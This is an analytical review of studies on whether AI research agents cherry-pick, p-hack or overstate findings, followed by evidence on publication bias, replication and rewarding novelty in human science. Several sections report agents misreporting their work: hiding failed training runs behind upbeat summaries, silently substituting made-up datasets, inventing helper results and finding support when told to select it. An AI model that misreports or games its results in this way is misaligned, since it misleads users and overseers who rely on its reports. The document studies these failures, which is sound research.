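Research agents do cherry-pick and overstate, but how often depends heavily on the system and on what people ask it for. In one experiment, a coding agent usually concluded that a dataset didn't support a hypothesis, but when instructed to look for support, it found some in nine out of ten runs. In another experiment, agents with six days to write a conference paper dropped their most marketable claims because the evidence went against them.

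### Choosing by the test score

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) audited two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist. It used a newly invented task so that neither system could rely on memorised answers. A program has to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

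Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. They train a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and measure the winner once, at the end, on the test set. If they instead choose the winner by its test score, the winner's curse inflates that score.

To check whether the agents did this, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 research projects. The five ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. The researchers showed them to the component that selects which experiment the system will develop or report. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and repeated the selection. A system that chose by validation results would make the same choice both times. The table shows how often each system chose the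 best and the worst of the five, out of 200 choices in each condition.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist picked the experiment with the worst validation results about half the time. A careful researcher might avoid an experiment that did well on validation and badly on the test, because that gap can mean a bug, but this wouldn't justify The AI Scientist's choice. Both systems' designers gave the selecting component access to the test scores, and it favoured high ones, so neither system had to deceive anyone to select this way.

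### Carelessness that looks like cheating

The other three tests in the audit mostly found carelessness. In one, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets for their experiments. The datasets ranged from very easy to very hard, but had random codes for names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, whatever order the list was in.

When given only the names of the datasets, The AI Scientist chose evenly across difficulty levels. When it was also given the best existing score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest fifth rose from 18% to 47%. This looks like cherry-picking, but it may not have helped the system much, because although high scores are more likely on easy datasets, the existing scores that a new method has to beat are also higher.

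Another test gave the agents two equally valid measures of accuracy. Luo and colleagues mislabelled some of the test data so that one measure made the results look worse in half the runs and the other did so in the rest. Agent Laboratory mainly followed the order in which the instructions listed the measures. With one order, it reported only the first measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where that measure made its results look worse. The AI Scientist reported both measures in just over half its runs, and in 40% it reported neither and used measures of its own. Each combination had only ten runs, so the test could have missed a weak preference for flattering measures.

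The test for data leakage produced the most misleading papers, although neither system trained on the test data. Luo and colleagues had flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so without leakage a method could score only about 80% or 70%. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist used a small sample of the data or made up its own dataset. Four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs and didn't mention them in its papers. The AI Scientist didn't always disclose its substitutions either.

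Agent Laboratory's log records a harmless reason for making up a dataset, which was to speed up training. But a component that selects for high test scores will tend to keep such a shortcut whenever it happens to raise the score. The finished paper then looks like deliberate cheating, although it resulted from an innocent shortcut and a bad selection rule.

### What the logs reveal

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect each of the four flaws in a separate set of 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. For selection by test score, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%.

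With the logs and code, the auditor caught 78% of the flawed projects but still flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten had a given flaw, the auditor would correctly flag 78 of every 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would have the flaw. The auditor also had the advantage of being told which flaw to look for. For flaws that rarely occurred naturally, the researchers planted examples by hand, and these may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

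The audit used the systems' default models from 2025, with one replacement, so it is now dated. Newer models may make fewer careless choices, but they wouldn't fix the selection problem by themselves. A developer who shows test scores to the component that does the selecting risks the same bias with any model.

### Success reported after failure

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* traces how false reports of success got through a pipeline of several agents. Claude Code ran the experiments and summarised them. Another agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the experiments from those summaries instead of the raw logs. The summaries emphasised encouraging numbers and left out basic failures, so the evaluating agent had little chance of noticing the failures.

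Some of the failures were severe. In one attempt, Claude Code ran into computing limits after completing only 1% of the planned training. It replaced the new method it was supposed to test with a simpler standard one and described the change as in line with cutting-edge research. Agents also tested a hypothesis even though their baseline, the existing method they wanted to improve on, performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison with it meaningless.

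*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* does not report how often agents overstated their results in its four attempts. The researchers also noticed these problems while trying to get a paper published, and a false report of success is easier to notice than a false report of failure. Only one attempt produced a paper, which reported a negative result about why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards fails. Before submission, people working with Claude Code edited the paper twice, once to tone down overoptimistic claims.

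### What agents do when asked for support

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same survey data and varied the request between three versions. The agents studied whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) each did 20 independent runs per request.

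The neutral request simply asked the agents to test the hypothesis, and both mostly didn't cherry-pick, though they had plenty of opportunity. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, and about 19% of its estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts. It could therefore have presented around ten results in an average run as support, but it concluded in only two of 20 runs that the hypothesis was supported. Codex did so in three.

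The second request described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third told it to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| Runs that found support, out of 20 | Neutral request | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
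| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The stated belief made little difference, and chance could explain the small increases. Telling Claude Code to select supporting results greatly changed its verdicts but hardly affected its estimates. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, which could also be chance. Claude Code did change its methods; for example, its use of ordinary linear regression fell from 60% to 22%. But the new methods gave much the same range of estimates, and the agent drew a different conclusion from those estimates.

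Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing decision rules. Such a rule might state in advance that the hypothesis is supported only if at least four of six outcomes show a significant negative effect. Twelve of Claude Code's 20 plans had no such rule under the instruction to select, compared with 9 under the neutral request.

Their own counts suggest that this explains only a small part of the change. None of the 11 runs with a rule found support under the neutral request, but at least six of the eight with a rule did under the instruction to select. Only two of the 20 conclusions written under that instruction quoted a rule from the plan, down from ten under the neutral request. Writing a rule in advance seems to do little good if the agent can ignore it when it writes the conclusion.

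In a larger experiment, Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 analysis sessions on four papers with two coding agents. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarises this work together with another study. Requests that were neutral or hinted at a direction shifted the agents' estimates only modestly, but explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate their estimates as *p*-hacking does.

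The finding about neutral requests agrees with that of Alizadeh and colleagues, but the finding about inflated estimates seems to conflict with theirs. This may be partly because they looked at all the estimates a run produced, and an agent can pick the most favourable one without changing the overall range. Findings also conflict on stated beliefs, which did shift the reported estimates in an experiment by Miao and colleagues where each agent had to choose one of 100 analyses.

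### A request for any finding at all

Asking an agent for a compelling finding can lead it to report a false one, even if the request doesn't specify the result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four agents tested was 98%. A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time.

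Someone running independent tests until one was significant would need about 15 tests to match Opus's rate and 41 to match GPT's. If only one in ten such datasets contained a real effect, and the agents always found it, 17% of Opus's significant findings and 11% of GPT's would be true. These two models are much newer than those in the other studies here, so the problem hasn't disappeared as models have improved.

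The agents sometimes tried to correct for having run many tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had decided which analyses to count after seeing the data. If an agent looks at twenty relationships, pursues three and corrects for only three tests, its correction is much too small.

Gunsilius and colleagues also reran agents on different subsamples of real data. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it didn't search for significance is therefore weak evidence that it didn't. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently reported the same analysis.

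In a smaller demonstration, *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) gave two GPT-5.2-Codex agents data from a US health survey. One was told to produce evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to produce evidence of no such link. Each agent produced the evidence it was asked for.

The results conflict less than they seem to. For every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the first agent found a depression score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point scale (*p* = .0006). The second found a score 0.005 points higher (*p* = .855), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis can't rule out the effect the first one found, and treating it as evidence of no link would overstate the result.

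Much of the difference in method also came from the prompts. The first agent had to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, education, body mass and other factors, while the second had to ignore the survey design in its main analysis and adjust for little more than age and sex. With one run per prompt, the demonstration shows that an agent will carry out an analysis planned around a conclusion, but it provides little evidence about what agents choose without such instructions.

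### Agents that gave up their best claims

The best evidence against routine cherry-picking comes from much longer projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two then-unpublished papers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

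Before seeing any results, the team surveyed 12 collaborators. Of the 11 who answered the question, 7 expected the agents to *p*-hack or cherry-pick, and 4 of 11 expected them to misreport or lie about whether an experiment had succeeded.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of the model's calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no case where an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In the personas project, the agent had planned to claim that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but abandoned this after an early test found no effect. Later, it compared its method with a rival one on an equal training budget, and the result overturned what had become the paper's main claim.

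In the other project, a replication on a second model seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, which would have given it a more exciting paper. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times across the experiments. The main agents had instructions to double-check their helpers' work, and they caught every case.

The agents had some reason to exaggerate, since their goal was an acceptable paper and an automated reviewer kept rejecting their drafts. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Experiments by Li and colleagues on the wording of papers suggest that caution tends to lower scores from automated reviewers, so the agents did roughly the opposite of what would have raised their scores. But they weren't being trained on those scores, and an agent trained on thousands of such reviews might behave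 differently.

A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software also ended in a negative finding. The agent had registered its hypotheses in advance. None of the three main runs involved deliberate misreporting, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 63%. The Opus agents also knew they were being evaluated.

### Overstating a negative result

The agents reported individual experiments honestly but still drew unsound conclusions. Both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on detecting changes in data, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then made "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal would work.

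A nonsignificant result from a weak test is poor evidence against an idea, as with AutoDiscovery's reversals. If an idea has a 50% chance of being right, a nonsignificant result from a test with a power of 0.24 lowers that chance only to 44%. Nobody measured the power of these agents' experiments, but Kirgis and colleagues judged them underpowered because the agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.

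The agents could have done more. In the project on detecting changes in data, the agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, although the original deadline was 110 hours away, and finished with 59% of its budget for model use unspent. The GPT agent instead spent its budget for model use in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate on a larger scale.

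Whether these papers count as evidence against reward hacking depends partly on how the term is defined. Kirgis and colleagues limited it to deceiving the reviewer with a marketable but unsupported claim, but some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had learned too little to write one, so a negative paper may have been the easiest way to finish.

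David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". This is compatible with the log review, because an agent can make questionable choices after seeing the data and still report every experiment accurately. So an absence of concealment doesn't rule out milder forms of cherry-picking.

### Telling the causes apart

An agent may overstate its findings because a reward for novelty selected the most exciting ones, because its training taught it to please people, because the user asked for a finding, or because it misunderstood its own results. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) draws a related distinction between lacking the ability to find the truth and letting something other than the evidence shape a conclusion. Critics of human research often assume that leading researchers are able to find the truth and that outside pressures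 bias their conclusions, but we can't assume that research agents have this ability.

An incompetent agent should make unflattering mistakes as well as flattering ones, while an agent that aims to please should mostly make flattering ones. Luo and colleagues could test for this because they controlled which of two accuracy measures was flattering. Agent Laboratory's choices followed the order of the list, which points to incompetence. The underpowered negative results in Kirgis and colleagues' study also look more like poor judgement than an attempt to impress.

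But flattering errors can still come from incompetence. If an agent makes random mistakes and a selection rule keeps the highest scores, nearly all the surviving mistakes will be flattering. To separate the effect of the mistakes from the effect of selection, a researcher has to examine both discarded and published experiments, or change the scores as Luo and colleagues did. They reversed the test scores and kept the experiments and the selecting component the same, which isolates the effect of the selection rule.

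Alizadeh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about the effect of instructions. Claude Code used the same model and data throughout, and only the request changed, so the request must explain the increase from two supportive verdicts to 18. The vitamin D demonstration can't separate the causes, because its prompts changed both the goal and the prescribed methods. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations, there was no real effect to find, so the agents' significant findings were false. But the error rates alone don't show how much of the searching came from the request and how much the agents would have done anyway.

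*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* suggests that agents overstate their success because developers train language models with human ratings that reward agreeable, helpful answers. This is plausible, but the four case studies can't test it, and no other study here isolates the effect of that training. Claude Code reached 18 supportive verdicts and Codex reached five under the same instruction, so the choice of agent matters. But the two differ in their models, training and software, and any of these could explain the gap. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, using identical research tasks.

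In a related benchmark on reproducing published social science, Alizadeh et al. found that giving agents the original paper biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible. The agents may have learned in training to supply the expected answer, or they may just trust published papers.

None of these studies trained agents to seek novelty either. The scores that Luo and colleagues reversed measured task performance, not how surprising a result was. Yang and Shi came closer with their judge-optimised harness. They compared the same models with and without instructions shaped by a novelty rating, and precision fell with those instructions. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had an incentive to produce a publishable paper, but their training didn't reward surprising claims, so their restraint doesn't show how they would behave if it did.

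## What did human science learn from rewarding novelty?

Scientists have competed for decades in a system that favours new, positive findings, much longer than any experiment with AI agents has run. Null results, where a test finds no significant effect, are now rare in many journals, and about half of the published social science claims that researchers retest fail to replicate. Scientists also describe their work more boldly than they used to. Smaldino and McElreath cite a count of abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, which found that the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 2,500% more frequent between 1974 and 2014. It is harder to establish how much of this the rewards caused.

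### The missing null results

Publication bias is the tendency for a study's results to affect whether it gets published. It is hard to measure because unpublished studies usually leave no trace. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) estimated it for political science by comparing published results with the results researchers should have been getting. The paper used a language model to read about 100,000 articles published since 2010. Of the 39,820 that used statistics, 94% reported a significant effect in the abstract and only 1.7% reported nothing but null results.

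To estimate how many null results there should be, Briggs and colleagues assumed that three-quarters of political scientists' hypotheses are true and took the average power of the tests, 0.25, from earlier research. On these figures, 80% of tests should give null results, and a study with five independent tests should find nothing significant about a third of the time (0.8⁵). In their model, a study with no significant results has about a 4% chance of being published with a null result in its abstract. They assume that any study with a significant result is certain to be published, so it is about 26 times as likely to appear as a null one. Other plausible assumptions give ratios between roughly ten and a few hundred.

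Only a very large error in the power estimate could explain the gap. If power were twice as high, about 9% of five-test studies should still produce only null results, which is five times the share of abstracts that report only null results.

Researchers also contribute to the problem before editors see their papers. Briggs and colleagues cite research on survey experiments in which null results often went unpublished because the researchers never wrote them up. They also cite a study of a journal's confidential submissions, in which the papers already showed signs of *p*-hacking when submitted and peer review hardly changed the pattern.

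The share of abstracts reporting only null results was 1.8% in 2010–2014 and 1.7% in 2020–2024, even though many more authors now share their data and code. Among preregistered studies, whose authors file a plan before they collect or analyse the data, it was 6.3%. But authors who preregister may be more willing to report null results anyway.

Publication favors positive results less strongly in some other fields. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites figures showing that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

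### Accepting papers before the results are known

In a Registered Report, researchers submit their question and methods before they collect data. Before anyone knows the results, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish the study. A positive result therefore doesn't improve the researchers' chance of publication.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

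Good hypotheses alone can't explain a 96% rate of positive results. Even if every hypothesis were true, honest tests would reach that rate only if their power were at least 0.96, far above what is usual in psychology. A rate of 44% is much more plausible, since about 43% of results would be positive if half the hypotheses were true and the tests had a power of 0.8.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of topic, since researchers may prefer Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt or for replications of disputed findings. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons with smaller gaps, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. Both combined Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies. The gaps may have been smaller because ordinary preregistration commits authors to a plan but still allows journals to reject a paper because of its results.

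Registered Reports don't seem to be less original than ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the two groups about equally novel and creative, and rated the Registered Reports more rigorous. With only 29 Registered Reports, though, the study could have missed a modest loss of novelty.

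### Do surprising findings replicate less often?

Registered Reports show what happens when positive results are no longer rewarded, but a positive result needn't be surprising. The best-known evidence on surprise comes from *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. Of the 97 studies with positive results, 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction the second time. If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have done so. The average effect in the replications was half the original size.

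The project also recorded a rating of how surprising each original result was. More surprising results replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.24 between surprise and replication. If the relationship is roughly linear, that corresponds to success rates of about 26% for the more surprising half of the studies and 46% for the less surprising half. With so few studies, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.42 and −0.05.

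The direction of the correlation is what we would expect if surprising claims have lower priors, but there are other explanations. Editors may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. The field may also matter, since 25% of the social psychology findings replicated, compared with 50% of those in cognitive psychology. If social psychologists also publish more surprising results, some of the correlation could come from other differences between the fields, such as cognitive psychologists' greater use of high-powered designs. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication somewhat better than surprise did, with a correlation of −0.33 for the original *p*-value.

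A much larger project published its results in April 2026, but it can't settle the question. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction, 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% when each paper counts equally. Other definitions of success gave rates from 29% to 75%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

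Tyner and colleagues didn't analyse which kinds of claim failed, so their study neither supports nor undermines the 2015 result on surprise. They also point out that some decline was to be expected because they selected only positive results.

The project was part of SCORE, a US-funded programme on the credibility of research. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the rest of the programme. Two groups of human forecasters correctly predicted 76% and 78% of replication outcomes. None of three automated methods was consistently effective, but the programme began in 2019, so this doesn't show what current language models could do. Human experts can therefore often recognise unreliable claims, yet many still get published.

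### Are unreliable papers cited more?

One possible reason is that reviewers knowingly accept a higher risk of error in exchange for a more interesting paper. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) proposes this explanation. The 80 papers it studied came from three replication projects covering psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. That is a large difference, because even papers in *Nature* received only about 44 a year at the time.

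In the same sample, papers that experts had expected to fail to replicate were also cited more. This fits the idea that reviewers notice the weakness and accept it, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that they have no causal evidence. They did not observe the reviewers' decisions, and citations are only a rough measure of interest.

The correlation itself is also uncertain. It held in several versions of their analysis, but they mention that earlier work, which pooled replication projects without adjusting for other differences, found a slight correlation in the opposite direction. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concludes that citations don't predict replicability.

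There is better evidence that failed replications do little to reduce a paper's influence. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations mentioned the failure, and they detected no change in the citation gap. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 papers and did find a decline, but it averaged only 14%.

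If unreliable papers really are cited more, a reward based on predicted citations, such as the one Tong and colleagues used, favours whatever made those papers unreliable. Even if reliability and citations are unrelated, the reward gives no protection against false claims.

### How careful laboratories lose

These correlations don't show how rewards change the way people work. Smaldino and McElreath built their simulation to test whether rewards could worsen scientific methods even if nobody cheats or deliberately responds to the rewards.

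It has 100 laboratories. Each has a power of 0.8 and an effort score from 1 to 100, which stands for everything the laboratory does to avoid false positives. More effort means fewer false positives but also slower work:

false positive rate = power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

chance of starting a study in each period = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

In the model, one in ten new hypotheses is true. Laboratories publish all their positive results and none of their negative ones, and they earn one point for each paper on a new hypothesis. The table shows the consequences for three levels of effort. All the laboratories start at an effort level of 75.

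| Effort | False positive rate | Papers per 100 periods | True papers per 100 periods | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 8.0 | 88% |

A laboratory that reduces its effort from 75 to 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers. It starts only 22% more studies, and most of the extra papers come from false positives.

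The careless laboratories even publish more true findings, because the model is set up so that less effort doesn't reduce statistical power. But readers can't tell which findings are true, and laboratories at the lowest effort publish more than seven false findings for each true one.

After each period, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one with the most points. The copy inherits its parent's level of effort, with a small random change in 1% of cases. Over a million periods, effort falls and the share of false findings rises, although no laboratory chooses to reduce its effort.

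This simulation rewards the number of positive findings, not how surprising they are. Smaldino and McElreath expect that including prestigious journals in the model would add pressure for surprising results, which are more likely to be false, but they didn't test this.

### Why replication didn't stop the decline

Smaldino and McElreath then let the laboratories replicate published findings, on terms that strongly favoured care. Laboratories could publish every replication, whatever its result, for half a point. The laboratory that had discovered the original finding gained 0.1 points if it held up and lost 100 if it failed. Replications grew from 1% of studies to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

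The main reason is that the simulation copies the highest scorer, so average scores matter little. In a simpler version with only two levels of effort, frequent replication could give careful laboratories the higher average score. But the highest scores still went to careless laboratories that had by luck avoided a failed replication.

For example, suppose a careless laboratory has published 20 papers, each with a 10% chance of a failed replication. The chance that it has no failures is 12%. Among ten such laboratories, there is a 73% chance that at least one has no failures, and that laboratory has the many papers that carelessness allowed it to publish, without the penalty for a failed replication.

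A second reason, judging by the formulas, is that careless laboratories are also bad at replication. A false finding passes a replication 5% of the time at an effort of 75, but 67% of the time at an effort of 1. About 47% of new findings fail replication by another laboratory if every laboratory is careful, but only 32% fail if every laboratory makes the least effort, even though 88% are then false. The penalty therefore becomes less common as more findings are false. Careful laboratories also incur it often, because some of their findings are false and some replications miss a real effect.

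### Objections and remedies

The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how strongly it affects real science. Smaldino and McElreath didn't test their full range of assumptions. They expect the result to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if less effort produces more papers. At least the first condition is clearly true in many fields.

There is less evidence of a steady decline. Smaldino and McElreath's own review found that average statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences stayed roughly constant between 1960 and 2011. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication rates over the years they studied. Selection may have had most of its harmful effect before these periods, or other forces may be limiting it. Smaldino and McElreath point out that scientists also advance through the quality of their work and the respect of their peers, and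 that most want to find the truth.

Better methods can survive in such a model if funders reward them directly. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Correction to 'Open science and modified funding lotteries'*, simulated funders that hold a lottery among all proposals with sufficiently rigorous methods. This reduced false discoveries even though laboratories still gained from publishing more. The lottery worked especially well when journals also published more negative results and reviewers became more accurate. Without funding for rigour, those changes still reduced published false discoveries but were less likely to improve laboratories' methods.

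A different objection is that people blame publication bias too much for low replicability. Vu and Faridani prove that it has no effect on how often published findings with a given *p*-value replicate, as long as publication depends only on the *p*-value. If journals reject nine out of ten findings with a *p*-value of .2, the published ones are a random tenth, so they are as reliable as the rejected ones. They attribute low replicability to low statistical power. Forecasts based on their model, which used only the original *p*-values, were more accurate than prediction markets.

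The proof fits the earlier example of an agent that got 125 significant results from 1,000 tests. Of those results, 64% are true whether or not the agent also publishes the 875 null results. Hiding null results is harmful because it conceals failed tests and encourages researchers to keep searching until something is significant, which breaks the proof's assumption that each *p*-value comes from a single test.

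The proof also doesn't cover journals that select for surprise. Imagine 100 studies with a *p*-value of exactly .05, which multiplies the odds of a real effect by about 2.4 if the tests have a power of 0.8. Half test ordinary hypotheses with a prior of 50%, and half test surprising ones with a prior of 10%. About 46% of the 100 findings are true. If a journal publishes all the surprising findings but only ten of the ordinary ones, 29% of the findings it publishes are true. So a preference for novelty lowers the share of published findings that are true, even at a given *p*-value, where publication bias towards significant results may be fairly harmless.

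### What carries over to AI agents

If a developer keeps the version of a research agent with the most impressive findings, they are copying the top scorer, as the simulation does, and that version may be careless and lucky. A scientist may take years to pass on a method, but a developer can run thousands of identical copies of an agent in a day. If one copy tends to misread a certain kind of data, the others probably will too, so having them replicate its findings may expose few of its mistakes.

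But a developer can avoid relying on luck by running each version of an agent hundreds of times, having a reliable independent system retest a random sample of its claims, and comparing the versions' averages. Science can't do this because nobody can rerun a scientist's career. In the two-level simulation, careful laboratories could do better on that comparison.

Agents also make careful work cheaper. In SCORE, a team of nearly 500 people reanalysed 100 papers, with at least five analysts for each. The analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. An agent could routinely run five reasonable analyses of every claim and report how much the results differ. Briggs and colleagues estimate that using a language model to extract the information from a paper costs about a thousandth as much as using a research assistant.

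Making research quicker and easier doesn't remove the incentive to cut corners, though. The careless laboratories in the simulation gained much more from false positives than from the time they saved. An agent rewarded for positive findings would still benefit from false positives even if saving time didn't matter, and it could search for them with less effort than any laboratory.

AI agents have no careers, so damage to their reputation gives them no obvious reason for caution, but they also don't need to publish to keep a job. Their behaviour depends more on what their training rewarded, and a developer can make that reward depend on the result of every retest. Scientists are penalised much less reliably for false claims, since most later citations of a study that failed a retest don't mention the failure.

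A developer who logs every run can also count the null results, whereas Briggs and colleagues had to infer how many were missing from assumptions about statistical power. Human researchers often don't keep or share enough for outsiders to check even their published results. SCORE found available data for only 24% of 600 papers. When authors shared both data and code, 91% of the papers tested were at least approximately reproducible from the same data, compared with 38% when checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

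A developer can change an agent's reward in the next training run, much faster than scientific institutions change. Outside the top three political science journals, for example, the share of statistical articles with a preregistration rose from almost nothing in 2015 to only about 7% in 2023. A developer could copy the Registered Report format immediately by scoring an agent's plan before the experiment and giving the same reward whatever the result.

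Developers may not want to reward caution. If customers prefer the agent that reports the most exciting discoveries, a company that rewards caution could lose business to one that doesn't. Developers would then be in much the same position as the laboratories in the simulation.

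## Can a score pay for surprise only when the claim is true?

Rewarding surprise encourages false claims, but a developer who stopped rewarding it would get fewer discoveries. A payment rule designed for betting markets can avoid both problems. It rewards an agent for knowing something that others don't and penalizes it for being wrong. For the rule to work, someone other than the agent must determine what others already believe and whether the claim is true.

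### The case for surprise

*Which Findings Should Be Published?* (Frankel and Kasy, 2022) models a journal whose readers use its results to choose a policy. Publishing a result draws attention away from other studies. Even a solid result has no immediate value to offset this if it leaves the policy unchanged, so the best rule favours results far from what readers expected.

The score should depend on how far a result should move beliefs, which isn't the same as how dramatic it looks. Suppose readers' beliefs about an effect follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Three studies each report an estimate two standard errors above 0. An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 moves the readers' best guess to 1. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 5 moves it to only 0.38, because the study is so imprecise. An estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2 also moves it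 to 0.38.

Frankel and Kasy acknowledge that selecting on results biases the published estimates. They also find that a precise null result can be worth publishing, because it stops readers from overreacting to noisy evidence later. But their main model leaves out how researchers respond to the publication rule. The model supports showing people surprising results, which is safer than rewarding an agent for producing them.

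Unusual work also appears to have more influence. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) built a model that predicts which keywords and which cited journals will appear together in future papers. Among nearly 20 million biomedical papers, those with the least expected combinations of both were about five times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited of their year. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, however, found that the most influential of 17.9 million papers combined mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones.

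Neither study measured whether the papers were right. An unusual combination of topics can lead to an unsurprising conclusion, and the data leave out unusual projects that never led to a paper. The results support letting agents explore widely, but they don't justify rewarding improbable claims.

### Why surprise or accuracy alone isn't enough

Campbell and Gustafson model publishing with a preference for novelty. A journal accepts a positive result with probability (1 − prior)^*m*, where the prior is the probability that the hypothesis is true before it is tested, and a larger *m* means a stronger preference for novelty. If tests have a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of .05, a researcher publishes the most when *m* is 1 by testing hypotheses with a prior of 47%, and 93% of the positive results will be true. When *m* is 5, the best prior is 11% and 67% are true. When *m* reaches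 15, the best strategy is to test only false hypotheses and publish the false positives.

Giving the same rewards only for true findings helps, but not enough. At *m* = 15, the best prior rises from zero to about 6%, and 48% of the positive results are still false. The agent loses nothing by reporting them, so the score needs to penalize false claims.

Rewarding accuracy has the opposite problem, because an agent that chooses its own questions can stick to obvious facts. When Yang and Shi scored the optimiser by the number of true claims, the panel's average prior probability that the resulting claims were true rose by 6.2 percentage points.

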